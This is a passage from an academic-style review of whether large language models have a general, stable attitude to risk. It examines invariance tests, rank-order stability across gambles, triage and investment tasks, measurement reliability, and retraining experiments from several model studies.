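Testing for invariance exposes habits like this. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded their token gamble in 37 ways that kept the information the same. They also swapped the order of the options and varied whether the model saw all eleven sure amounts together or one at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent did not change when they swapped the options, and it was identical across the most stable 80% of the rewordings. Opus 5's differed by 0.95 tokens depending on the order of the options, and by 1.46 depending on whether it saw the amounts together or separately. In the earlier worked example,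 a difference of one token changed the predicted investment by almost a quarter of the money.

It isn't always obvious which changes are irrelevant. Another 31 variants add a sentence to the prompt, such as one saying that a financial adviser will review the answer. Mikaelson and colleagues treat these additions as irrelevant to a genuine preference. But many people would choose more carefully if they expected to explain themselves to an adviser, and this wouldn't show that they lack a risk attitude.

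### From ranking to prediction

A model can pass both tests on one gamble and still show a different risk attitude on another. When Mikaelson and colleagues switched from tokens to dollars and raised the expected value from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's risk premium rose from zero to about 8%. The premium rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. No single premium describes any of these models, but their order from least to most cautious was the same at $10 and $10 million.

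Rank-order stability requires only this agreement in order. It rules out each task producing its own arbitrary ordering. Psychologists have long treated it as a defining feature of a trait. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes how researchers throughout the twentieth century looked for a nearly constant ranking of people across situations and repeatedly found correlations that were low but above zero.

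Which model was more cautious depended on the task. When the models chose tokens on behalf of a person, Opus 5 was much more cautious than Sonnet 5, with a certainty equivalent of 7.98 compared with 9.48. In the dollar gambles, Sonnet 5 was more cautious.

As with households' insurance choices, even a perfect ranking of models would not let a bank predict whether one of them will recommend a particular pension fund. Close agreement between tests isn't enough either, as the price lists in the Dutch study by Bokern and colleagues showed. Predicting a model's choices in a new task is a stricter test. Researchers should fix the prediction in advance and pick a task in which a risk-neutral chooser would decide differently. They can run this test on a single model.

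### A common cause

A model's choices on one task might predict its choices on others even if it has no general risk attitude. For example, a company could train its model on separate sets of cautious examples about investments, medicines and insurance. The model's investment choices would then help predict its medical advice, and it would be more cautious than a rival's model in all three domains. But the three habits could be separate inside the model, so retraining it to invest boldly might leave its medical advice unchanged.

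Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. They contrast this with the prevailing theory of validity, which centres on meaning and correlation. By their standard, a high correlation between two risk tests does not establish that either one measures a risk attitude.

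A latent variable is a quantity that researchers infer from a pattern of scores, like the general factor of risk preference in the Basel–Berlin data. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, the same three psychologists argue that a latent variable can cause differences between individuals without acting as a cause inside any one of them. For example, the imaginary company's policy of caution explains why its model differs from the rival's in every domain, but the policy is not a mechanism in the model. Weinberger instead claims that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within each subject, and Borsboom (2015) responds to that claim in *What is causal about individual differences?*

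To show that a model has one underlying risk attitude, researchers need to change the model and check whether its choices in other tasks move in the predicted direction and by the predicted amount. Such interventions are hard to do with people, but researchers can retrain a language model or alter its internal activations while it answers. They also have to check questions unrelated to risk, because an intervention that made the model favour the answer "B" could change its results on every risk test too.

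### How much noise can explain

When two tests disagree, the usual defence is that both are noisy. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much disagreement noise can account for, in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904). In modern notation,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Reliability is the share of the differences between choosers that isn't random error. If the true correlation is 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. The limits on human correlations in the previous section come from the same formula, with a true correlation of 1.

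A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for people. *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in a Popular Risk-Aversion Task?* (2019) uses data from people who took Holt and Laury's test twice, and estimates that the variance of the measurement error is about equal to the variance of the number of safe choices. A simple regression that predicts something else from the measured number would then give only about half the true effect.

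Averaging repeated answers makes a test more reliable. If single answers have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, the average of 10 answers has a reliability of 0.91 and the average of 50 has 0.98. In the example, the observed correlation would rise from 0.4 to 0.73 with 10 answers per test and to 0.78 with 50. Asking a person the same question fifty times is expensive, and people get bored and remember their earlier answers. A model can be asked many times for little money, each time in a new conversation with no record of the others. If two tests of a model still disagree after hundreds of samples, random error probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

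More samples make an estimate more precise, but they don't remove a bias that comes from the prompt. If listing the sure amount first makes a model more likely to take it, all fifty answers will share that bias. Researchers can vary the prompt and average over the versions, but this only reduces bias from the features they think to vary. A shared bias can also make tests agree more than they should, as response habits may have done in the Dutch study. If two tests both list the sure amount first, models that tend to pick the first option will look cautious in both.

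A test with the same amount of error is also less reliable when the people taking it are more alike, as Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out in *The reliability paradox*. Suppose that after repeated sampling the error in a certainty equivalent has a standard deviation of 0.1 tokens. The reliability is 0.99 if the models' true certainty equivalents have a standard deviation of 1 token, but 0.5 if they have a standard deviation of 0.1. In Mikaelson and colleagues' basic token gamble, five of the nine models had a certainty equivalent of 9.50 when they chose for themselves. Small errors could easily decide the order of models this close together, so a weak correlation between this gamble and another test would not be strong evidence against a single attitude behind both. To test for a single attitude, researchers would need gambles on which the models differ more.

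### Whether caution with money should extend to health

Expected utility theory gives little reason to expect a single risk attitude across domains, as the philosopher Lara Buchak explains in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. Under the theory, a chooser is risk averse about money only because each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, as in the CRRA formula. This has no implications for health, because the utility of extra years of life is a separate matter. A person could value a second $50 much less than the first but a second year of life as much as the first. They would then be risk averse about money and risk neutral about years of life, without any inconsistency.

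As noted earlier, someone may take a sure sum because they have little use for more money or because they dislike uncertainty. Buchak objects that expected utility theory has to describe both as diminishing utility of money. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, represents the dislike of uncertainty with a separate function. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = u(worse outcome) + w(p) × [u(better outcome) − u(worse outcome)],

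where p is the probability of the better outcome. (Buchak writes the function as r, but here r already stands for the CRRA coefficient.) If w(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If w(p) is smaller than p, the chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts for less than its probability, and the chooser is cautious. With w(p) = p² and utility that simply tracks money, a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth only $25.

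The two theories can make the same prediction for one gamble and different predictions for the next. Suppose a model finds 5 sure tokens as good as a 50% chance of 20. This fits both CRRA with r = 0.5 and a weighting function w(p) = p² with every token valued equally. As the earlier table showed, the CRRA model should invest $3.30 of its $10 and pay at most $102.40 for insurance against a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The model with w(p) = p² should invest nothing, because each invested dollar lowers the worse outcome by $1 and adds only 0.25 × $2.50 = $0.625 for the chance of the better one. Without insurance, it is sure to keep $9,000 of its $10,000 and has a 90% chance of keeping another $1,000, which it values at 0.81 × $1,000 = $810. It should therefore pay up to $190 for full cover. A prediction may fail because the researcher chose the wrong theory, even if the model's attitude is perfectly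 stable.

Buchak describes the function w as a person's general willingness to risk something worse for a chance of something better. If it is general, it should apply to health as well as money, which is a principled reason to expect some transfer between domains. To predict choices about health, though, a researcher would still need to know how much utility the chooser attaches to each health outcome. *What is risk aversion* argues that attitudes to risk are not a special kind of attitude, wholly distinct from desires. If that is right, someone might hate to leave a patient's recovery to chance but happily leave a prize to chance, so transfer would not be guaranteed.

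People can also dislike risk for different reasons. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities, a tendency to ignore very unlikely outcomes, and a wish to avoid the worst case. Someone who minds only unknown probabilities would look cautious in the balloon task, where the player doesn't know when the balloon will burst, and risk neutral on a price list that states every probability. Their scores on the two tests would differ even though their attitude had not changed.

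### Stable patterns that depend on the situation

Mischel and Shoda argue that a person's behaviour can vary a great deal between situations and still follow a lasting pattern, such as being friendly with colleagues but withdrawn with strangers. They think psychologists looked for the wrong kind of stability. Averaging over situations discards the pattern as if it were error.

Their main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp, where observers followed children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. The observers recorded how each child behaved when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers then compared each child's behaviour with the average for each situation. One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him but less aggressive than average when another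 child was friendly. A second child was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way.

To test whether these patterns lasted, the researchers compared two separate sets of occasions for each child. If the differences between situations were noise, each child's two patterns would have had an average correlation of zero. The average was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly and helpful talk. All were statistically significant, but even the highest left much of the variation unexplained.

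Some models may show patterns of this kind. In the token gambles, Opus 5 was more cautious with its own tokens than with those of another AI system, with certainty equivalents of 9.10 and 9.48. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was less cautious with its own, at 9.60 against 9.18. Both differences were statistically reliable but smaller than the one-token step between the sure amounts. Researchers would need to find the same differences in new gambles to establish a stable pattern.

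All four models described above became more cautious as the stakes rose, so that rise is weaker evidence of individual patterns. Mischel and Shoda subtracted the behavior common to everyone in a situation before they looked for individual patterns. Doing the same here would leave only the differences in how steeply the models' caution rose.

A model's risk-taking may vary with the situation in a consistent way. Its answers can then be repeatable and invariant, and researchers could predict its choices in new cases, but its rank among other models may change from task to task. Because researchers could call any inconsistency a pattern after the fact, they need to say in advance which features of a situation matter and then test the model on new situations that share them. Mischel and Shoda found such features by asking children and staff at a summer camp to describe one another and noting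 the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him". They warn that behaviour won't vary meaningfully with features that matter only to the researcher.

### What counts as one individual

In studies of people, it is usually clear who the subjects are, but "GPT" might mean a company's whole series of models, a single version, or a version with particular instructions. Mikaelson and colleagues found an average certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4 mini was clearly risk averse at 7.23, while its successor, GPT-4.1 mini, was slightly risk seeking at 10.02. Claude Opus 5.5 was more risk averse than Opus 5 and refused very often. A measurement of one version therefore isn't a reliable guide to the next, even under the same product name.

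It makes sense to treat a single trained network as the individual whose risk attitude is being measured, but its behaviour also depends on its settings and instructions. If a network told to act as a careful retiree is cautious about gambles, investments and health, it may be following that description consistently without having any risk attitude of its own. High correlations between tests across a hundred such personas would mostly reflect how well the network plays a role. Versions of one model family pose a similar problem because they may share training data and methods, so nine versions provide less evidence about models in general than nine unrelated models would.

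The instructions also affect whose attitude a test measures. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between AI systems that act as proxies, which should copy their users' risk attitudes, and off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes developers should set or limit. When Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose for a person, they told the models to estimate that person's preferences. The 7.98 from Opus 5 may therefore reflect its estimate of human caution more than its own caution. The clearest approach is to treat a network with fixed settings and instructions as the individual, and to test separately how far results carry over to other personas and versions.

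### A chooser with no wealth

People have savings, income and debts when they make financial decisions. A model has none, so researchers who use gambles to predict its insurance choices have to assume a level of wealth. The earlier worked example estimated r at 0.13 by counting only the tokens as the model's wealth, but then used a wealth of $10,000 to predict an insurance price of $100.60.

Suppose instead that a token is worth a dollar and that the model also has its $10,000 when it faces the token gamble. Someone with that much money would have to be extraordinarily cautious to give up a dollar on average to avoid such a small gamble, so r comes out at about 200. With this r, the model should pay almost $900 for the same insurance, nearly nine times the earlier prediction, even though its answer to the gamble hasn't changed.

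A price of $900 is absurd, but expected utility theory has trouble with small gambles in general. Buchak describes the economist Matthew Rabin's proof that, under the theory, someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money. Few people would accept that conclusion. One possible response is to assume that people judge a small gamble on its own and ignore their wealth, as the calculation with an r of 0.13 did. Researchers can at least ask people about their wealth and test whether it affects their choices.

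The problem disappears if utility is linear in money and caution comes entirely from Buchak's function w. The chooser with w(p) = p² pays up to $190 whether they have $10,000 or $10 million, because their wealth doesn't change how they value the loss. Otherwise, researchers could state a customer's wealth in the prompt for both the gamble and the insurance question. Both choices would then assume the same wealth, but the model would be choosing for a customer, and its answers might reflect how cautious it predicts customers would be.

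## The view that models have a general risk attitude

The simplest account of a model's choices is that it has one attitude to risk, cautious or bold, in every decision. There is some reason to expect this, because developers train one network for every subject and reward much the same manner whether the question is about a pension or a rash. Caution learned on one subject could therefore spread to others. If it does, the models that are boldest with investments should also be boldest with patients, and a hospital could learn something from a bank's tests of the same models.

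The best evidence for this view comes from *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026). They gave three very different tasks to 100 people and six models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2). They conclude that most of these models have a stable risk attitude across tasks.

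### Separating perceived risk from the decision

If one nurse sends a patient straight to a doctor and another asks the patient to wait, the first may be more averse to risk, or may just think the patient is sicker. To separate the two explanations, Sun and colleagues collect a rating of the danger from 0 to 100 with each decision and compare what choosers do at the same rating. The three tasks are:

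- a drone flight across a grid of 10 rows and 20 columns, with walls and a hidden wind, after which the chooser rates how dangerous the flight was;
- emergency triage, in which the chooser follows a simulated patient's vital signs, rates the patient's risk and assigns an urgency level from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (can wait);
- an investment, in which the chooser sees 60 past price changes for three assets, rates the risk of the market and divides money among them.

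The researchers scored each decision from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). In triage, the score is the urgency level, since letting a patient wait despite a high risk rating is bold. In the investment task, bolder choices put more money in the most volatile asset. For the drone and investment tasks, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the choices of all the models and people into five groups.

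They then fit a curve for each model and task with ordered logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that come in ranked categories. The probability that the decision Y falls in category k or a more cautious one is

P(Y ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₖ − βx)), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4,

where x is the danger rating divided by 100. The four thresholds θₖ set how readily the model picks cautious options overall. The slope β, which the researchers call risk sensitivity, sets how much the rating matters. When β is negative, as it was for every model in every task, a higher rating makes cautious decisions more likely.

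The curve gives the average decision at each rating. The paper's measure of risk attitude is the area under the curve between x = 0 and x = 1, which is the average decision over all possible ratings and lies between 1 and 5. For example, a hypothetical model with a β of −6 and thresholds of −6, −4, −2 and 0 has an average decision of about 4.4 at a rating of 0, 3.0 at 50 and 1.6 at 100, and its area is 3.0. If all four thresholds rise by 1, the model picks cautious options more readily and the area falls to about 2.55.

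The area only ranks choosers by how cautious they are. It doesn't measure a risk premium, because none of the tasks offers a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds. We therefore can't tell how much average payoff a model with an area of 2.55 gives up to avoid risk.

### How repeatable the answers are

A fitted curve means little if a model responds inconsistently to the same situation, so Sun and colleagues ran each model 30 times under each of three fixed conditions (low, moderate and high risk), starting a new conversation each time. The second and third columns of the table average these results across the three tasks. The second shows how much a model's danger ratings varied under identical conditions, as a percentage of its mean rating. The third shows how often the model made its most common decision among trials with similar ratings. The last three columns rank the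 models in each task from most cautious (1) to boldest (6), based on a separate 100 trials per task.

| Model | Variation in ratings | Most common decision | Drone rank | Triage rank | Investment rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
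| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the models were fairly consistent across repeated trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly varied at all. Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 were each less consistent in one task than they were on average. Qwen3-Max's danger ratings in the drone task varied by 51.6% of their mean, although its flying was consistent among trials with similar ratings. Grok 4 made its most common triage decision only 66% of the time, compared with at least 91% for every other model.

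The third column is a weak test by itself, because a model that made the same decision whatever the danger would score 100%. But the slopes show that decisions did change with the ratings. The researchers don't report results for reworded prompts, so the evidence concerns repeatability, not invariance to wording.

### Whether the order survives

All six models tested ranked in exactly the same order on the triage and investment tasks, which is the study's strongest result. Two unrelated orderings of six models would match once in 720 times. The researchers compared three pairs of tasks, so the chance that at least one pair would match by luck is about 1 in 240.

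The drone task ranks five of the models in the same order as the triage and investment tasks, but Grok 4 took the most risk in the drone task and the least in the other two. Sun and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two tasks order each pair of models. Tau is the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number ordered oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Six models make 15 pairs. The drone task reverses the five pairs that include Grok 4 and keeps the order of the other 10, so tau is (10 − 5) / 15 = 0.33. The p-value is 0.469, which means that random rankings would give a tau at least this far from 0 almost half the time.

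Without Grok 4, tau is 1.00 for every pair of tasks. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and a random order would match a given one or exactly reverse it 2 times in 120, so the smallest p-value tau can produce with five models is 0.017. The researchers report the same p-value for Kendall's W, which measures agreement among all three tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. That value matches a standard approximation for larger samples, but it is too high here, because three random orderings of five models would all match only once in 14,400 tries. Even if researchers could drop whichever of six models fitted worst, chance would produce perfect agreement among the rest at most once in 2,400 tries.

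So the agreement probably isn't luck, but dropping Grok 4 changes the claim that the data can support. With all six models, W is about 0.62 and the same approximation gives a p-value of about 0.10. Predicting whether a seventh model will behave consistently requires knowing how often models fail to. With one failure in six, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from under 1% to about 64%.

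One argument for excluding Grok 4 is that its decisions were the least consistent, and Sun and colleagues say that a fitted attitude doesn't reliably describe a model whose decisions fluctuate arbitrarily. But they describe Grok 4 as a domain-specific exception because its ranks didn't fit, and they didn't exclude it under a consistency rule. Such a rule would also have been hard to apply, since Grok 4 made its most common investment decision 97% of the time, compared with 70% for Gemini 3 Pro, which they kept.

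They also conclude that a measurement of a model's risk attitude in one domain "retains predictive value in others". At best, this holds only for comparisons between models, such as whether GPT-5.2 will be bolder than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models' ranking by slope β changed across tasks. The slope matters because two models with the same area can behave very differently. The invented model with an area of 3.0 makes an average decision of 1.6 when it rates the danger at 100. A model that always makes the middle decision also has an area of 3.0, but it would be far bolder in an emergency. Sun and colleagues suggest that the slope depends partly on the task, for example on the range of ratings that the situations call for and on what the decision categories mean. These factors can also affect the area. If a model's ratings in one task all fall between 40 and 70, most of the area under its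 curve comes from ratings it never gave.

### What else could keep the order the same

Models could also come out in the same order in all three tasks because they use the 0 to 100 scale differently, rather than because they differ in risk attitude. Suppose two models make identical decisions about every patient, but one always rates the danger 17 points lower. At any given rating, the low rater is facing a sicker patient than the other model, so its decisions at that rating look more cautious. With the invented model's thresholds and slope, a shift of 17 points has the same effect as raising all four thresholds by 1, and the area falls from 3.0 to about 2.55. A model that rates low in all three tasks would therefore look more cautious in all three, even though its decisions were no different.

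Researchers could check this by ignoring the ratings and comparing the models' decisions under the fixed conditions. Sun and colleagues have published the trial-level data needed, including the repeated trials.

Another problem with the drone task is that its score may reflect how a model finds its way through obstacles more than how cautious it is. On steps when the wind is blowing, the score compares the number of moves up or down with the number of moves right, towards the goal. The researchers count moves up and down as cautious because they treat them as corrections for the wind. But the wind pushes the drone left or right, and the start and the goal are in the same row, so moving up or down can't correct for it. A pilot mostly has to move up or down to get around walls.

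The model also gives its danger rating after the flight, once it has seen a summary that includes its collisions and remaining battery. A badly flown route could raise the rating, so it can't be treated as the belief that led to the moves. For the investment task, the researchers say that asking for the rating at the time of the decision avoids rationalisation after the fact.

Defenders of a general attitude could reasonably drop the drone task. The remaining two tasks, triage and investment, rank all six models in the same order, so Grok 4 would no longer be an exception. But the case for a general attitude would then rest on one pair of tasks. Defenders would also have to explain why the drone task puts the other five models in that same order. If the drone score doesn't measure caution, something else must produce the order, possibly a habit in how the models use the rating scale.

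### The missing comparison with people

All 100 human participants also did the three tasks, through a graphical interface and with at most 15 minutes for each. Sun and colleagues ran the human experiments partly to compare how stable models and people are across domains, but they don't report how well people's ranks agreed across the tasks. There is therefore no human benchmark for calling the models' agreement a trait like the ones people have.

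If people's ranks agreed as weakly on the drone, triage and investment tasks as they did on the Basel–Berlin tasks, the match between triage and investment would make the models look much more consistent than people. If people's ranks agreed strongly, that would suggest that the shared design, with its danger rating before or after each decision, produces agreement in anyone who takes the tests. Among the models, the rank correlation between triage and investment is 1.00. The correlation of either with the drone task is 0.14 when Grok 4 is included, about the same as for many pairs of Basel–Berlin tasks.

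They report that people's risk attitudes cover a broad range and that the models cluster in a narrow part of it, close to the human average. They attribute the clustering to alignment training, in which developers adjust a model to human preferences, and suggest that this training averages over the people who give feedback. But they acknowledge that behavioural data can't show whether the differences between models come from training data, architecture or alignment, and the same is true of the similarities.

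The models' range is narrower partly because there are only six models, compared with 100 people. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 100 draws are about 5 standard deviations apart on average, while the highest and lowest of six are about 2.5 apart. Six people picked at random would therefore also cover only about half the range of the full group. Measurement error could widen the human range further, especially if people completed fewer trials than the models' 100 per task. Comparing standard deviations, corrected for measurement error, would show whether models are more alike than people.

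### Fifty models and five tests

Other researchers have given standard economic tests to many more models. An early version of one such study, from 2024, covered 30 models. The researchers asked each model whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and then how much of $10 it would put into a bet with an even chance of doubling or losing the money. Models that called themselves risk-loving bet about $1.55 more than the rest.

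That bet has an average gain of zero. A risk-averse chooser should therefore bet nothing, and a risk-neutral one has no reason to prefer any amount. Yet every model bet at least $0.71 on average. The labels did help predict which models would bet more, but even the models that called themselves risk-averse took risks for no average gain, which is not risk-averse by the usual definition.

In the latest version, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, extend the study to 50 models and change the bet. It now has a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it, so each dollar gains 15.5 cents on average and, as in the investment question described earlier, a risk-neutral chooser should bet everything. Besides the label and the bet, they use three more tests:

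- a rating of the model's own willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10;
- a choice among six lotteries, from a certain $28 to an even chance of $2 or $70;
- a score from 0 to 10 for how much of $100 to put in a stock market fund instead of Treasury bonds.

Each model answered each question 100 times. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that every model has a "risk persona" that stays consistent when the test or the amount of money changes.

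There is fairly good evidence that models keep a similar rank in risk-taking when the amount of money changes. When the stakes were multiplied by 10 and by 100, a model's original rank explained between 45% and 95% of the variation in its new rank, depending on the test. This shows rank-order stability only within one question at a time.

Their evidence across tests comes from regressing each of the other four results on the labels. Models that more often called themselves risk-loving rated their willingness to take risks higher and bet more than models that called themselves neutral, but they did not take significantly more risk in the lottery or fund questions. Models that more often called themselves risk-averse gave lower self-ratings and took less risk with the lotteries and the fund, although two of these three results were significant only at the 10% level. They did not bet significantly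 less. The significant results are all in the expected direction, but neither label predicts all the choices.

A more direct test is to correlate the average results that Ouyang and colleagues publish for each model. Across the 50 models, the amount bet has a correlation of 0.31 with the fund score and −0.06 with the lottery choice. The correlations for the other four pairs of numerical tests lie between 0.04 and 0.23. Random error can't explain such low correlations, because each average is based on 100 answers. With a typical spread of answers, the error in a model's average bet is around 20 cents, while the averages range from $0 to $9.56.

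Many of the 50 are small open models that may not have understood the questions, but the results are no more consistent for larger models. Among the twelve closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the correlations between the bet, the lottery choice and the fund score are all within 0.1 of zero, though estimates from so few models are rough.

The answers of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, illustrate the low correlations. It called itself risk-averse in all 100 answers, yet rated its willingness to take risks at 7 out of 10 every time. It always chose the second-safest lottery, an even chance of $24 or $36. If it has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) and no other wealth, that choice implies a coefficient r of at least 1.16. With that r, it should bet at most about 53 cents. It bet $4.44 on average, which implies an r of about 0.16.

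Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet $9.56, almost what a model that simply calculated expected value would bet. But it usually chose the second- or third-safest lottery, even though expected value favours the two riskiest. The next section considers expected-value calculation as a rival explanation for models' choices.

These results are hard to reconcile with the perfect agreement between triage and investment. The newer study tested more recent models, which may be more consistent. The triage and investment tasks also both use a danger rating from 0 to 100 and apply the same curve to it, so they are more alike than a bet and a lottery list.

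### Retraining a model to be good

A common cause should also show up when researchers retrain a model. Ouyang and colleagues retrained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The training was about good conduct rather than gambles, but they expected it to make the models more cautious because models with better safety ratings had tended to be more risk-averse.

The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, a small open model that started with little alignment training. The lottery column runs from 1 for the safest choice to 6 for the riskiest.

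| Version of Mistral 7B | Called itself risk-averse | Self-rated willingness (0–10) | Bet out of $10 | Lottery (1–6) | Fund score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 of 100 | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Trained on harmless answers | 100 of 100 | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Trained on helpful answers | 100 of 100 | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Trained on honest answers | 100 of 100 | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
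| Trained on all three | 100 of 100 | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three kinds of answer became more cautious on every test, as a general attitude predicts. This is the study's best evidence for a common cause. But the version trained on helpful answers became more cautious on some tests and less cautious on others. It called itself risk-averse every time and chose safer lotteries than the original, yet it rated its willingness to take risks higher and put more money in the fund.

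There is also reason to doubt that the fully trained version was expressing caution. When told to be risk-loving, it still bet nothing and chose the second lottery every time. The researchers take this as evidence that alignment creates a lasting aversion to risk, but a habit of answering "B", the letter of the second lottery, would produce the same lottery choices. The retraining also seems to have weakened the model's response to instructions, since the version trained on honest answers bet slightly less when told to be risk-loving ($4.01) than when told to be risk-averse ($4.33). The full training cut Mistral's score on a test of recognising sentiment from 70% to 17%, though most of its other abilities changed less.

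Across the five retrained models, a 10% increase in the score for ethical answers was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking, depending on the test. The regression uses 500 answers from each model but only five changes in ethical score, one per model. Mistral had the largest improvement in ethics and one of the largest falls in risk-taking, while GPT-4o barely changed on either. With so few models, Mistral has a large influence on the slope, much as Grok 4 has on Kendall's tau. Retraining also changes much else in the model, which makes it hard to isolate a common cause. Steering a model's activations is more targeted, and experiments discussed later compare its effects on self-reports and behaviour.

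## The view that models are calculating expected value

A model can answer the same way every time without having any attitude to risk if it works out the average payoff of each option and picks the larger. It will prefer a 50% chance of 20 tokens to 9 sure tokens, and 11 sure tokens to the gamble, however the researcher words the question. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that recent models look so stable because they maximise expected value more often than older models do, and not because they have anything like a personality.

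Someone who always picks the option with the higher expected value is risk neutral by definition, so a simple coin flip can't show whether a model is calculating expected value or has a risk-neutral disposition. The difference shows up when the calculation becomes hard or impossible. Someone who doesn't mind uncertainty should still not mind it when the odds are vague, but a model that only applies a formula may behave quite differently once it has no numbers to put into it. It may also apply the formula to one question and not to the next. That would explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the study by Ouyang and colleagues, bet almost everything when expected value favoured betting, but usually chose one of the safer lotteries when expected value favoured the riskiest.

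### The stability test

The test starts from the token gamble described earlier, a 50% chance of 20 tokens against sure amounts from 5 to 15, with 50 answers for each amount. The basic prompt tells the model that it is playing a choice game and must assess internally which option is better for it. The researchers then change the prompt in six ways:

- the response format, which is multiple choice, free text or JSON (a structured data format);
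- the order of the two options;
- the presentation, with all eleven sure amounts in one conversation or each in its own;
- the reasoning, with the model either explaining its thinking first or giving only an answer;
- structural rewordings, which keep the information the same but put it in a table, write "5 in 10 times" for 50%, or adopt the voice of a contract, a game-show host or a film-noir narrator;
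- semantic additions of one sentence, for example that most people choose the certain amount, that the tokens have no use, or that it is a Tuesday.

Mikaelson and colleagues count 37 structural versions and 31 semantic ones, although their appendix lists only 31 structural versions, including the original prompt. For each kind of change, they report the largest difference between the resulting certainty equivalents. They leave out the 20% of structural and semantic versions with the most variable results, so a score of zero for either kind doesn't mean that no rewording affected the model.

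Two of the structural versions also include an instruction that the model's goal is to maximise its tokens, which the original prompt doesn't. This is arguably new information, because it gives a cautious model a reason to set its caution aside.

### Why 9.5 counts as risk neutral

A risk-neutral model's result is 9.5 if it takes the sure amount in the tie at 10 tokens, 10 if it splits evenly there, and 10.5 if it always gambles there. All three fit a model that maximises expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues describe GPT-5.6's average of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, which assumes that the model takes the sure amount in the tie.

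Other data make that assumption reasonable. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often seven models gambled when the gamble and the sure option had equal expected values. In the condition that covered all seven, six gambled in only 14% to 38% of these ties, while GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, gambled in 57%. Still, expected value gives no reason to prefer the sure option in a tie, so a model that reliably does so is following a second rule or has a very slight dislike of risk.

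The ladder of whole tokens could also hide a somewhat stronger dislike of risk. Anyone whose certainty equivalent lies between 9 and 10 makes the same eleven choices, and under CRRA that covers every r from 0 to 0.13. Mikaelson and colleagues ran a finer test, using dollars with steps of 2.5% of the expected value, and GPT-5.6 Sol was still risk neutral at the lowest stakes. But the prompt for that test states the gamble's expected value, so the model didn't have to calculate it.

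### Fifteen OpenAI models

Mikaelson and colleagues tested how stability changed across five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with three sizes in each. They varied only the format, order, presentation and reasoning. Answers to a repeated prompt varied less with each generation, except that GPT-5.6 mini varied more than GPT-5.4 mini. Sensitivity to changes in the prompt also fell with each generation, except in the two smaller sizes at GPT-5.4. Within each generation, larger models were more stable.

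Over the same period the full-size models moved towards risk neutrality, with most of the change between GPT-4.1, which had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, and GPT-5.1, which had one of 9.29. The smallest models' certainty equivalent first fell, from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, and came within half a token of neutrality only at GPT-5.6.

The researchers call the joint rise of stability and risk neutrality a striking coincidence, and their hypothesis predicts it. But the pattern comes from five generations of models from one company, and the training data, the training methods and almost everything else changed over those generations. Any two properties that improved steadily in those years would correlate about as strongly.

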